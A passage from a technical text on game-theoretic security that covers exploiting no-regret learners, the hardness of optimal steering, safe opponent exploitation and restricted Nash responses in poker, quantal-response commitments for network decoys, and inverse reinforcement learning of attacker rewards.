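The simplest rule is to choose the action with the highest total so far. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, calls this "follow the leader" and shows that it can fail badly. A guard who knows the rule can stand each night at the depot with the higher total. The raider then earns nothing, although always raiding A, or always raiding B, would have earned about 2/3 a night. Hartline proves that any rule without randomness can fail this way.

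Multiplicative weights is the standard randomised rule. If $S(b)$ is the total that action $b$ would have earned so far, the attacker chooses $b$ with probability

$$P(b) = \frac{e^{\eta S(b)}}{\sum_{b'} e^{\eta S(b')}}.$$

This is quantal response with running totals in place of current values. The step size $\eta$ sets how fast the attacker reacts. After ten nights with the guard at A, a raider with $\eta = 0.05$ chooses B 62% of the time, and one with $\eta = 0.5$ chooses B 99% of the time. With a well-chosen step size, Hartline's bound on the average regret is $2h\sqrt{(\ln k)/T}$ for $k$ actions and payoffs between 0 and $h$. For the raider, that is about 0.11 a night over 1,000 nights.

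Multiplicative weights is a *mean-based* rule. Such rules give an action a probability of at most $\gamma$ if its total payoff trails another's by more than $\gamma T$, where $\gamma$ shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. EXP3, a rule for learners that see only the payoff of the action they took, is also mean-based.

Swap regret is a stricter measure than external regret. For each action, it compares what the attacker earned in the rounds when it chose that action with what the best replacement action would have earned in those same rounds. An attacker can have no external regret and still have high swap regret.

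### Repeating the commitment

A defender facing a no-regret learner can get close to its Stackelberg value, the payoff from its best commitment, by playing a slightly altered version of that commitment in every round. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves this for games in which the learner has no weakly dominated action, meaning one that is never better than some mixture of its other actions. The attacker doesn't have to watch the defender beforehand or believe an announcement, because it learns the right reply from its own results.

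The defender needs the alteration because an attacker left indifferent can choose the wrong reply without regret. Conitzer's two-by-two game, in which the leader's best commitment is worth almost 2.5, shows the trade-off. If the leader plays Up with probability $1/2 - d$, the follower loses $2d$ whenever it chooses Left instead of Right. With an average regret of $r$, the follower can therefore choose Left in at most a fraction $r/(2d)$ of rounds. Each of these costs the leader 2, so the leader averages at least

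$$2.5 - d - \frac{r}{d}.$$

The best choice is $d = \sqrt{r}$. If the follower uses multiplicative weights, Hartline's bound gives $r \approx 0.017$ over 10,000 rounds, which guarantees the leader about 2.24. Over a million rounds, the guarantee rises to about 2.42. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) derives the same square-root relation for general games and shows that it is essentially the best possible.

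The guarantee holds only against a single learner. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which the leader earns strictly less than its Stackelberg value. It also proves a replacement guarantee based on what the leader would earn if the learners could coordinate their replies through a shared signal.

### A sequence that earns more

A defender can sometimes do better by changing its strategy partway through. Deng and colleagues show this with the following game, in which the defender chooses the row and its payoff is listed first. Here $s$ is a small positive number.

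| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, $s$ | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The defender wants to play Bottom while the attacker plays Right, but no fixed commitment makes that profitable. If the defender plays Bottom more than half the time, the attacker prefers Mid. If the defender plays Bottom half the time or less, its average payoff is at most 0 whatever the attacker does. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

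Now suppose the defender plays Top for the first 500 of 1,000 rounds and Bottom for the rest, with $s = 0.1$. For simplicity, assume the attacker always picks the action with the highest total, starts with Left, and moves to Right when Left and Right tie.

| After round | Total for Left | Total for Mid | Total for Right | Attacker's next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
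| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right |
| 999 | −449 | −1 | 0 | Right |

Mid would have been the best reply throughout the second half, but the attacker avoids it because of its poor record in the first half. The defender earns 2 in each of the last 450 rounds, for an average of 0.9 per round over the whole game. Deng and colleagues prove that the average approaches 1 against any mean-based learner as the game gets longer and $s$ gets smaller.

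The attacker in this example has no external regret, because it earns 0 in total and no single action played in every round would have earned more. But Mid would have earned it 1 in each of the 450 rounds in which it chose Right, so its swap regret is 450.

A no-swap-regret learner can't make this mistake for long. Each action such an attacker plays must be close to a best reply to the defender's average strategy over the rounds in which the attacker plays it, or the attacker would have swap regret. The defender could have committed to that average strategy from the start, so its average payoff in those rounds can't be much above the Stackelberg value. Since this is true for every action, the same limit applies to the game as a whole.

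An attacker with only two actions gets this protection from ordinary no-regret learning. Swap regret adds only one comparison, which is to exchange the two actions everywhere, and the regret for that exchange is the sum of the two external regrets. For attackers with more actions, *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that, conversely, if a learning rule doesn't keep swap regret low, then in some game the defender can beat its Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per round.

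An attacker who suspects manipulation can therefore protect itself, since standard methods convert any no-regret rule into a no-swap-regret one. Learners with limited resources can also protect themselves. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) presents a rule that never exceeds its budget and needs no prior knowledge of the game. The other player's total payoff against this rule can exceed a budgeted version of the Stackelberg benchmark by at most order $\sqrt{T}$.

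### When the defender's losses are the attacker's gains

In a zero-sum game, a defender can gain little by exploiting even a mean-based attacker. The maximin calculation for the depots showed that, whatever share of nights the guard spent at A, the raider would have earned an average of at least 2/3 a night by always choosing one of the two depots. The raider therefore earns at least 2/3 a night minus its average regret, however the guard arranges its moves.

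The same argument works in any zero-sum game. If $v$ is the game's value per round to the defender, the best total the defender can get from any sequence over $T$ rounds lies between $Tv$ and $Tv + \text{Regret}$. Against a no-regret learner, the defender's gain per round over maximin play shrinks to zero as the game gets longer. Over 1,000 nights against the multiplicative-weights raider, knowing the update rule perfectly could lower the defender's average loss from 0.67 to 0.56 at best.

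*Noise Shapes the Surplus* (2026) describes the learner's regret as a budget the defender can draw on. The defender uses up part of this budget when its average strategy departs from maximin play. For example, if the guard is at A on 70% of nights, an attacker who always raided B would average 0.70 a night, so the defender gives up 0.03 a night. To come out ahead over a long game, the guard must stand at A on close to two-thirds of nights and gain from the order of its moves. The guard who beats "follow the leader" also stands at A on two-thirds of nights.

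In *No Coin Left Behind*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) work out how much of the regret a defender can collect from an attacker that uses a follow-the-regularized-leader rule. These rules, which include multiplicative weights, choose the mixed strategy that maximizes past total payoff minus a penalty for extreme choices. The defender's surplus, which is its total gain above the value of the game, comes from two sources.

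*Passive surplus* comes from the attacker's early mistakes while the defender simply repeats its maximin strategy. Add a third depot, C, which is worth 1/2 and never guarded. With the guard at A two nights in three and at B otherwise, A and B each pay the raider 2/3 on average and C pays 1/2. A multiplicative-weights raider begins by choosing each depot a third of the time, and each raid on C saves the defender 1/6. Treating time as continuous, the total saving over a long game is

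$$\frac{\ln(3/2)}{\eta} \approx \frac{0.41}{\eta}.$$

The saving doesn't depend on how poor a target C is, because the raider loses more per visit to a worse target but abandons it sooner. In general, passive surplus grows in proportion to $1/\eta$ and to the number of inferior actions. Without C there is no surplus, because A and B give the raider equal payoffs and it has nothing to unlearn.

*Active surplus* comes from the attacker's delayed reaction to changes, and the defender can gain it even with only A and B. Suppose the guard repeats the pattern A, A, B. After two nights at A, the raider leans slightly towards B, just as the guard moves there. For small $\eta$, this saves the defender about $\eta/4$ a night, or $\eta T/4$ in total. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that in games with random payoffs, the defender can gain active surplus of order $\eta T$ with high probability.

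A slower learner therefore gives up more passive surplus but less active surplus. The attacker's best compromise is a step size of order $1/\sqrt{T}$, which limits the total surplus it gives up to order $\sqrt{T}$. With three depots and 1,000 nights, that step size is about 0.04. The pattern A, A, B then saves the defender about 20 of the 667 it would otherwise lose. A raider who noticed the pattern could hit the unguarded depot every night and earn 4/3 instead of 2/3, so the defender risks losing an extra 0.67 a night to gain 0.02.

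*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) analyses a safer way to use the prediction, in which the defender plays the best single action each round against the attacker's current probabilities. At the two original depots, the guard goes to A whenever the raider's probability of choosing A is above 1/3, and to B otherwise. If the prediction is right, the expected loss is at most 2/3 each night. The defender's total loss also exceeds that of the best possible sequence of actions by no more than the attacker's regret, so planning further ahead gains little.

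### Why the best sequence is hard to find

Planning ahead can matter a great deal when the two sides' interests are not exactly opposed, as the game with Top and Bottom shows. Deng and colleagues treat this planning as a control problem. A mean-based attacker's next move depends almost entirely on its running totals. They represent these totals as a point in space, which the defender's actions move. In each region of the space, a different action has the highest total. The defender looks for a path that keeps the point in profitable regions for as long as possible. Deng and colleagues left open whether any general method can compute the best path.

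In 2026 Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis proved that no efficient planner exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. Their theorem concerns a defender who knows both sides' payoffs and the attacker's exact learning rule. For some constant $c > 0$, no polynomial-time planner can guarantee a total payoff within $cT$ of that from the best sequence of single actions, so the shortfall per round doesn't shrink as the game gets longer. This limit still holds if the planner can use mixed strategies in every round. An earlier result by Angelos Assos, Yuval Dagan and Nived Rajaraman covered only multiplicative weights and planners that choose single actions. The new theorem applies to every fixed mean-based rule without hidden randomness in which $\gamma$ shrinks fast enough.

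The proof starts from the independent set problem. An independent set is a group of points in a network, no two of which are directly connected. It is NP-hard to tell networks with a large independent set from those in which every such set is at least 128 times smaller. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis turn each network of $N$ points into a game in which a profitable plan reveals a large independent set.

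The defender has a setup action and, for each point, an "activate" action and a "harvest" action. The attacker has a neutral action, a "rewarding" action for each point, and "alarm" actions for the points and connections. The defender earns 1 only when it harvests a point while the attacker plays that point's rewarding action. A good plan, where $k$ is a large even number, goes as follows.

1. The defender plays the setup action for $Nk$ rounds. This lowers the attacker's total for every rewarding action to $-k$ and for every alarm to $-3k/2$, while the neutral action stays at 0.
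2. It activates one point for $3k/2$ rounds. The point's rewarding action rises to $k/2$ and takes the lead, and its alarms rise only to 0.
3. It harvests that point for $k/2$ rounds, earning nearly 1 each time. Each harvest lowers the rewarding action's total by 1, until it is back at 0.
4. It moves on to another point that has no connection to any point already used.

If the defender activates a point connected to an earlier one, the alarm for that connection rises to $3k/2$, well above the rewarding action's $k/2$. The attacker then plays the alarm, and the defender earns almost nothing. The defender's total is therefore about $k/2$ for each point in an independent set. The harder half of the proof shows that every profitable plan, however it mixes and interleaves its actions, contains an independent set of comparable size, which can be found from how often the plan activates each point.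 A planner that came close enough to the best total would therefore solve the independent set problem.

This is a worst-case result about specially built games whose size grows with the number of rounds. It doesn't rule out finding a good sequence in a small game, and the authors ask whether small random changes to the payoffs would make planning easier. A defender that knows the payoffs can also still easily compute its best commitment and repeat it, but it has no efficient general method for finding out how much more it could earn.

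### Steering an attacker

Steering means choosing one's own moves so as to bring a learner to a particular strategy. Zhang, Du and Dong (2026), in *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games*, work out when this is possible for a player who knows the learner's payoffs and rule. They treat time as continuous. With one learner, the defender can reach every strategy that gives each of the learner's $n$ actions some probability if and only if two conditions hold:

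- some mixed strategy that uses all the defender's actions leaves the learner indifferent between all of its own, and
- the defender's actions can change the differences between the learner's totals in $n-1$ independent directions.

For several learners, they give conditions that are sufficient but may not be necessary.

The two depots meet both conditions. Guarding A two times in three leaves the raider indifferent, and the guard can move the one difference that matters up or down. To bring a raider with $\eta = 0.05$ from an even chance of raiding A to a 90% chance, the guard stands at B for about 22 nights, and the defender loses about 32. The guard can then stand at A for 44 nights while the raider drifts back to an even chance, and the defender loses about 12 more. The total loss is 44 over 66 nights, or 2/3 a night. The defender can move the raider wherever it likes, but it gains only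 the small active surplus by doing so.

If the defender doesn't know the attacker's payoffs, it must learn them while it steers. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar prove that knowing only that the attacker has no regret is not enough. They construct two games that look the same to the defender but give the attacker different payoffs. Whatever method the defender uses, some no-regret attacker keeps the defender below its Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per round in one of the two games. If the defender knew which game it was in, it could steer the attacker successfully, so the obstacle is learning the payoffs.

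However, the defender needs only the attacker's best-response regions, or the payoffs up to changes that leave those regions the same, such as multiplying all the attacker's payoffs by a positive number or adding an amount that depends only on the defender's action. Once its estimate is good enough, the defender commits to a strategy slightly inside the region it wants, as in Conitzer's game. The learning phase must take up a share of the rounds that shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

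Knowing more about the update rule makes this possible. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar give a method for a two-action attacker that always shifts towards the better reply to the defender's last move. The defender finds the boundary between the regions by repeated halving, much as in the search at the depots. Their other method infers the attacker's payoffs from changes in its probabilities, and applies to a family of gradual update rules whose step sizes and penalty the defender knows. If the raider uses multiplicative weights, one night with the guard at A changes $\ln(P(A)/P(B))$ by $-\eta$, and one night with the guard at B changes it by $2\eta$. A defender who doesn't know $\eta$ still learns that A is worth twice as much as B, which is all it needs. This assumes that the defender can see the raider's probabilities, but a real guard sees only one raid a night and would have to estimate them.

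A defender can need a very long time to learn how to exploit a mean-based attacker. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) shows that a player who doesn't know the learner's payoffs needs exponentially many rounds to approach the player's own Stackelberg value against some mean-based learners, but only polynomially many against any no-swap-regret learner. A mean-based learner responds to the whole history of play, so the defender may have to outweigh that history before it can test a new strategy. The learners that are easiest to exploit when the defender knows their payoffs can therefore be the hardest to learn about. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) studies a player who receives outside advice about the learner's algorithm, and lists security games as an application.

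Payments make steering easier. In *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, Yorulmaz and Başar (2026) study a mediator who sees only the outcome of each round and does not know the players' payoffs. By making payments and recommending actions, the mediator learns the payoffs and steers no-regret players to its preferred outcome among those where following its recommendations is in their interest. The average payment over $T$ rounds shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/8}$, so after a million rounds it is still about 18% of its original scale, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The method also requires players to learn separately in each setting the mediator announces, which an attacker need not do.

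## Responding to an inferred model that may be wrong

A defender's model of its attacker can be wrong because the defender has seen little of the attacker's behaviour, or because the attacker is a type the defender never considered. The attacker may also have behaved one way at first to draw a response it could then exploit. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) raises this danger for poker.

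A small error does little harm if the attacker doesn't react. Suppose the guard at the two depots believes that the raider is blind to B, when the raider actually goes there one night in twenty. A guard who always stands at A then loses 0.05 a night on average instead of nothing. The loss becomes serious if the raider notices where the guard is and switches to B permanently.

### The trade-off curve

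The guard can choose any coverage of A between the maximin 2/3 and the 1 that best exploits a blind raider.

| Probability of guarding A | Loss if the raider is blind | Loss to the worst attacker |
|---|---|---|
| **2/3** | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| **0.75** | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| **0.90** | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| **1** | 0 | 1 |

Each percentage point of coverage that the defender moves from B to A saves 0.02 a night if the model is right and costs 0.01 if the attacker is the worst possible one. The general problem is to do as well as possible against the inferred attacker $\hat m$ while limiting the loss to any other:

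$$\max_\sigma\; u(\sigma,\hat m) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \min_m u(\sigma,m) \ge v-\varepsilon.$$

Here $v$ is the payoff that the maximin strategy guarantees. A strategy's exploitability is how far its worst payoff falls below $v$, and $\varepsilon$ is the most exploitability the defender will accept. In the depot example, the solution is to guard A with probability $2/3+\varepsilon$, capped at 1.

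With only two depots, the trade-off is linear. In larger games, the first increase in risk usually saves the most per unit of risk. Suppose there is a third depot, C, worth 0.8 to the raider. The maximin strategy now covers A, B and C with probabilities 7/11, 3/11 and 1/11, and loses 0.73 a night. A defender who accepts a worst-case loss of 0.80 can leave C unguarded and cover A 80% of the time. This adds 0.07 to the risk but cuts the loss to a raider that always goes to A by 0.33, to 0.40. Moving the guard to A permanently saves another 0.40 but adds 0.20 to the risk. The first step saves more per unit of risk because the defender can take guard time from both B and C, whereas later it can only take time from B.

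Tossing a coin each night to choose between the maximin strategy and guarding A is a poor compromise. If the defender biases the coin so that the worst-case loss is again 0.80, the defender saves only 0.19.

### Restricted Nash response

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, find points on this curve by solving a modified game. They assume that the opponent follows the model with probability $q$ and plays freely otherwise. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes this as a hidden chance draw that sends play into one of two copies of the game. In one copy the opponent has to follow the model, and in the other it can do anything. The responding player doesn't know which copy it is in, so it maximises

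$$q\,u(\sigma,\hat m) + (1-q)\min_m u(\sigma,m).$$

The solution is called a restricted Nash response. At $q=0$ it is the maximin strategy, and at $q=1$ it is a full best response to the model. Johanson and his co-authors prove that no strategy that is equally or less exploitable does better against the model. With three depots, the defender plays the maximin strategy for $q$ below 2/11, guards A 80% of the time for $q$ between 2/11 and 1/3, and always guards A above 1/3. With two depots, the defender switches directly from the maximin strategy to always guarding A at 1/3, as it did when $q$ was the probability it assigned to the raider being blind.

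They tested the method in two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. They typically recorded 5 million hands of an opposing program's play and built a model from how often the program took each action. From this model they computed both a best response and a restricted Nash response with an exploitability of about 100 millibets per hand. A millibet is a thousandth of the smaller fixed bet, and a player that folds every hand loses 750 millibets per hand.

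| Program modelled | Best response: against that program | Best response: average over eight programs | Restricted response: against that program | Restricted response: average over eight programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PsOpti4** | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |
| **A60** | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 |
| **A80** | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 |
| **S1239** | 106 | 3 | 111 | 59 |

A60 is a weak program, yet every best response designed for a different opponent lost to it. The restricted responses won much less against A60 and A80 than the best responses designed for them, but they did not lose heavily to the other programs. An approximate equilibrium strategy averaged 56 against the same eight programs, and four of the seven restricted responses averaged more. Most of the advantage therefore came from games against the opponent each response was designed for.

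In a further test, an adaptive player faced two programs that nobody had modelled and chose among four counter-strategies during matches of 1,000 hands. It won more than the equilibrium strategy did when its counter-strategies were restricted responses, but it performed poorly when they were full best responses.

### Models built from few observations

A guard will observe far fewer than 5 million raids, and a restricted Nash response can fail when data are scarce. Johanson and Bowling (2009) show this in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*. With fewer than 100,000 observed games, raising $q$ made the response more exploitable and less profitable against the actual opponent. The response could do worse than an equilibrium strategy that ignored the data.

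A single $q$ expresses the same confidence in every part of the model, but in situations where the opponent had never acted, the model contained only a default guess. Records of the opponent playing against itself were of no use because it never entered large parts of the game. The useful records came from games against a program that never folded and otherwise bet at random, which drew the opponent into unfamiliar situations. A security force that never varies its patrols would have the same gap in its records.

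Johanson and Bowling's remedy, the data biased response, gives each decision point its own $q$. One version uses

$$q(I)=q_{\max}\frac{n_I}{n_I+s},$$

where $n_I$ is the number of times the opponent has acted at decision point $I$, and $s$ sets how much evidence the defender requires. With $s=1$, one observation gives half the maximum weight and nine give 90% of it. Where there are no observations, the opponent is free to do its worst. In a similar version, whose weight reached its maximum after ten observations, a record of 100 or 1,000 games produced very little extra profit but hardly any extra exploitability, provided that $q_{\max}$ was below 1.

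### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A restricted response accepts some risk in every round. In *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015), Ganzfried and Sandholm instead try to exploit an opponent without lowering the guaranteed average payoff over the whole match. They had earlier conjectured that this was impossible, according to Jeary and Turrini's *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023).

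Their method depends on *gifts*, the payoff an opponent gives up by choosing something other than a best response to an equilibrium strategy. The defender keeps an account $k$, which starts at zero, and may play only strategies whose exploitability is at most $k$. After each round it updates the account:

$$k_{t+1}=k_t+u(\sigma_t,a_t)-v,$$

where $\sigma_t$ is the defender's strategy and $a_t$ is what the opponent did. The payoff is an average over the defender's own random choices, so a lucky draw adds nothing. If part of the opponent's strategy is hidden, the defender credits itself only with the least favourable explanation of what it saw.

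At the two depots, the account never grows, because the maximin strategy leaves the raider indifferent and so always choosing A isn't a mistake. The defender therefore can't safely exploit even a raider that really is blind. The sighted raider that posed as blind would also fail against this defender, because its pose would have added nothing to the account and the guard would never have moved.

Suppose the game also includes the unguarded third depot from the multiplicative-weights example, worth 1/2. A raid there saves the defender 1/6, which goes into the account. The next night the guard can cover A with probability 5/6. If the raider goes to A, the defender expects to lose only 1/3, and the account rises to 1/2. The defender can then keep the guard at A all night, because the exploitability of doing so is only 1/3. If the raider goes to B, the defender expects to lose 5/6, and the account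 returns to zero. The average loss over the two nights is then 2/3, exactly the maximin loss. An attacker can still set a trap, but it must first give up at least as much, in expectation, as it can gain from the trap.

The original algorithms need an exact equilibrium strategy, which is infeasible to compute in most large games. Jeary and Turrini replace $v$ with the worst-case payoff of whatever strategy the player already has. The player can then exploit an opponent's mistakes and still be guaranteed at least that payoff, though it may be low.

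### Checking a response before using it

The program in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) guards against a wrong model with a final check on each strategy before playing it. The program departs from equilibrium only where it has confirmed statistically that the opponent does too, and it assumes the opponent's departure is the smallest consistent with the data. It computes restricted responses for several values of $q$, then calculates the exploitability of each complete strategy and discards any that exceed a fixed budget. A wrong model can therefore reduce the program's gains but can't push its expected loss past the limit.

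They tested this on 24 opponents in Leduc hold'em, a small poker game, with 800 hands per match and a budget of 0.15 chips per hand. By the end of the matches, the program was gaining 0.209 chips per hand over equilibrium play. A more cautious program, which switched to a full best response only after test bets had proved profitable, gained 0.034. Choosing between equilibrium and best response by coin toss gained 0.227, but one of the strategies used had an exploitability of 2.04. A restricted response with $q$ fixed at 0.5 gained 0.193 and happened to stay within the budget, so most of the program's gain came from this older method, to which the check added a guarantee of staying within the budget.

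Li and Huang also tested the program against an opponent that first displayed a weakness and then played the best reply to the program's response. The program lost 0.009 chips per hand to this opponent, compared with 1.25 when they removed the budget.

Caution made the program slow to act. Confirming that an opponent takes some action 28% of the time instead of 10% requires about 1,000 observations, but 800 hands supplied only tens of observations for each type of situation. Among 12 opponents with small weaknesses spread across the whole game, the program acted against one after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000.

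Calculating exploitability exactly is practical only in small games. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) adapts restricted responses to very large games by looking a limited number of moves ahead. Security games often aren't zero-sum. For such games, *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* (Damer and Gini) combines confidence in a prediction with a separate limit on risk. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) extends the idea to games with several opponents.

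### Coarse representations in poker

Poker also gives evidence that a simplified representation is a weakness. Limit hold'em has about $9\times10^{17}$ game states. In the 2007 experiments, Johanson and his co-authors reduced this to about $6\times10^9$ by sorting hands of similar strength into groups, each of which works like a superstate.

Several of the opposing programs played close to equilibrium in simplified games of this kind, but best responses still beat them. PsOpti4 lost 137 millibets per hand (the previous record was 75), and three programs that used a finer grouping lost 106, 118 and 33. Unfinished calculations may explain some of this loss, since the programs that lost 106 and 118 differed only in how long their equilibrium computation had run.

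The researchers recorded each opposing program's play and modelled it with their own grouping of the hands, which was unrelated to the program's. Unlike the defender in the barrier game, they could exploit a program without knowing the boundaries of its groups, but they needed an enormous number of observations.

Programs for no-limit poker, where players may bet any amount, group bets of similar size. Suppose the pot is 100 and a program recognises only bets of 50 and 100. It treats a bet of 74 as 50 and calls with any hand that has at least a 25% chance of winning, when it should require about 30%. An opponent with a strong hand can bet 74 and get called too often. Libratus, which beat four leading professionals in 2017, countered this by computing responses overnight to the unfamiliar bet sizes its opponents used most.

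In 2009, Kevin Waugh and colleagues showed in Leduc hold'em that refining an abstraction, or simplified version of the game, can make a program's strategy more exploitable. This happens because the program prepares for an opponent who is also confined to the simplified game. Suppose a guard assumes that every raider is blind to B. The guard is safe if the only rota available happens to be the 2/3 mixture, but if it can choose any coverage, it will always stand at A and become exploitable. Refining a player's own abstraction can't hurt if the player plans against an unrestricted opponent, as the attacker in the barrier game does, because every strategy it had before remains available.

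For years, researchers could measure these weaknesses in full-size poker only by finding an opponent that exploited them. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) made it practical to compute the worst case directly. In 2015, Michael Bowling and colleagues published a limit hold'em strategy that didn't group hands and had an exploitability of less than 1 millibet per hand. However, Davis (2015) points to extensive evidence that exploitability can be a poor guide to results against particular opponents, few of whom find the worst-case reply.

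### Committing against a noisy attacker

A defender can also prepare for error by assuming that the attacker's choices are noisy. Rahman, Sayed and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Best Response* (August 2026) for a defender who places a decoy in a computer network. The attacker knows the probability of a decoy at each machine but not where the decoy is. The simulations used networks of 8 and 16 machines, with real software vulnerabilities and payoffs from public severity scores. The researchers compared the usual Stackelberg commitment, which assumes a perfectly rational attacker, with one that assumes noisy choices (quantal response).

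In one 8-machine game, a moderately confused attacker did the most damage. The defender's payoff from its best commitment was −47.34 against an attacker with precision $\lambda=0.1$, fell to −51.19 at $\lambda=0.5$, and recovered towards −48.94 as the attacker approached perfect rationality. A nearly random attacker wastes many attacks, while a perfectly rational one responds to such small differences between targets that the defender can steer it towards the one that harms the defender least. An attacker between these extremes avoids the worst targets but is hard to steer. In a zero-sum game, a confused attacker can't do more damage than a perfectly rational one, because the attacker's best reply is by definition the most damaging.

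The difficulty of steering a noisy attacker also explains why the quantal commitment works as insurance. In one 16-machine game, the Stackelberg commitment left five machines equally attractive to the attacker. Its calculated payoff of −76.92 depended on the attacker picking the one the defender preferred. A noisy attacker chose each of the five equally often, and the payoff fell to about −77.4. The quantal commitment covered nearly the same machines, but its probabilities were chosen to allow for this split.

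The quantal commitment did better than the Stackelberg commitment in all 144 combinations of game, assumed precision and true precision. Rahman and colleagues then kept the assumed precision at 2 and tried 18 attackers, including some that didn't follow quantal response at all. The quantal commitment did better against 12 of them, including attackers with a different form of noise and attackers that settled near-ties in the way that hurt the defender most. It did worse, by 0.12 to 0.24, against four that usually or always attacked a single best target.

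The benefit was small in the game reported in most detail, between 0.03 and 0.49 on a payoff of about −77, or less than 1%. The paper's headline gains of 46% to 175% come from a separate set of 25 payoff settings and are hard to reconcile with these figures. The tests also didn't include existing methods that protect directly against an attacker's deviations.

Hedging of this kind can lose more than it gains in a zero-sum game, where there is no favourable tie-breaking to correct for. A guard at the two depots who assumes that a sighted raider has $\lambda=1$ should cover A about 78% of the time. This reduces the guard's losses by 0.03 a night if the assumption is right, but increases them by 0.11 if the raider is perfectly rational. *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (2020) found the same problem in randomly generated zero-sum games. Strategies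 from an equilibrium with a quantal opponent were highly exploitable, while a restricted response to a quantal model was much less so.

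## Inverse reinforcement learning applied to opponents

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means estimating the reward function that best explains an agent's observed behaviour, using whole trajectories rather than single steps. A raid on one of two depots shows which depot the raider preferred that night, but a single step through a building or a computer network shows much less, because an intruder may take it to reach something ten steps later. Much of the early work on IRL came from robotics, where machines learned tasks by watching people who, unlike attackers, had no reason to mislead them.

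### From trajectories to rewards

Suppose an intruder crosses a yard every night. The short route takes three steps and passes one lamp, and the dark route takes five steps. A camera records the intruder taking the dark route on 80 of 100 nights.

The observer first describes each trajectory by its *features*, the properties that might matter to the intruder. Here the features are the number of steps and the number of lit cells, so the short route is (3, 1) and the dark route is (5, 0). The observer assumes that the reward for a trajectory is a weighted sum of these counts, with unknown weights $\theta_{\text{step}}$ and $\theta_{\text{lit}}$.

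To find them, the observer needs a behavioural model, a rule that links rewards to choices. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a trajectory $\tau$ with feature counts $f_\tau$ the probability

$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f_\tau}}{\sum_{\tau'} e^{\theta \cdot f_{\tau'}}}.$$

This is quantal response applied to whole routes. Many distributions over routes would reproduce the average counts the observer recorded. This one has the highest entropy, so it adds no preference between routes beyond what the features explain.

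The last step is a gradient search. For each feature, the gradient is the observed average count minus the average that the current weights predict. With both weights at zero, the model predicts each route half the time, for an average of 4 steps and 0.5 lit cells. The camera recorded averages of 4.6 and 0.2, so the search raises the weight on steps, lowers the weight on lit cells and repeats until the averages match. If every action has only one possible outcome, the search can't get stuck at a local maximum that is lower than the global one. For actions with uncertain outcomes, Ziebart and his co-authors use an approximation.

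They tested the method on 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. On 7,403 trips held out of the training data, the predicted route covered 79% of the distance actually driven, compared with 72% for the fastest route. They propose using the same model to infer a driver's destination from the first part of a trip.

The search returns a single set of weights. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead compute a probability distribution over reward functions. Let $Q^*(s,a;R)$ be the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards, if the reward function is $R$. The probability of each observed action is

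$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\lambda Q^*(s,a;R)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\lambda Q^*(s,a';R)}},$$

where $\lambda$ is the agent's precision. The likelihood of a trajectory is the product of these probabilities, and Bayes' rule combines it with a prior over rewards. If the agent is probably heading for a goal, a suitable prior puts most states near the lowest possible reward and a few near the highest.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the agent follows a stationary strategy. An attacker that changes its behaviour after each encounter violates this assumption. Ramachandran and Amir also assume that the agent is trying to collect reward and isn't exploring, which is not true of an attacker that probes a network to find out what is there.

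The two likelihoods can assign different probabilities to the same behaviour. Suppose a traveller can take one direct road, or another road that later forks into two, and that all three routes are equally good. The first likelihood gives each route a probability of one third. The second gives the direct road one half and each branch of the fork one quarter, because it treats the forked road as one option at the first junction. An observer who used the second likelihood and saw the traveller take each route a third of the time would wrongly infer that the traveller prefers the forked road.

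### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

In the yard, the weights reproduce the 80% exactly whenever

$$2\,\theta_{\text{step}} - \theta_{\text{lit}} = \ln 4 \approx 1.39.$$

The gradient search, started from zero, stops at weights of 0.55 for a step and −0.28 for a lit cell, which describe an intruder who enjoys walking. Weights of −0.69 and −2.77 fit equally well, but describe an intruder who dislikes walking and dislikes light four times as much.

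Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the set of all rewards that make a given policy optimal. The set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, since every policy is then equally good. Ramachandran and Amir give a less trivial example, in which an agent keeps returning to a state from which it moves at random to one of three places, so any of the three could be the one it wants.

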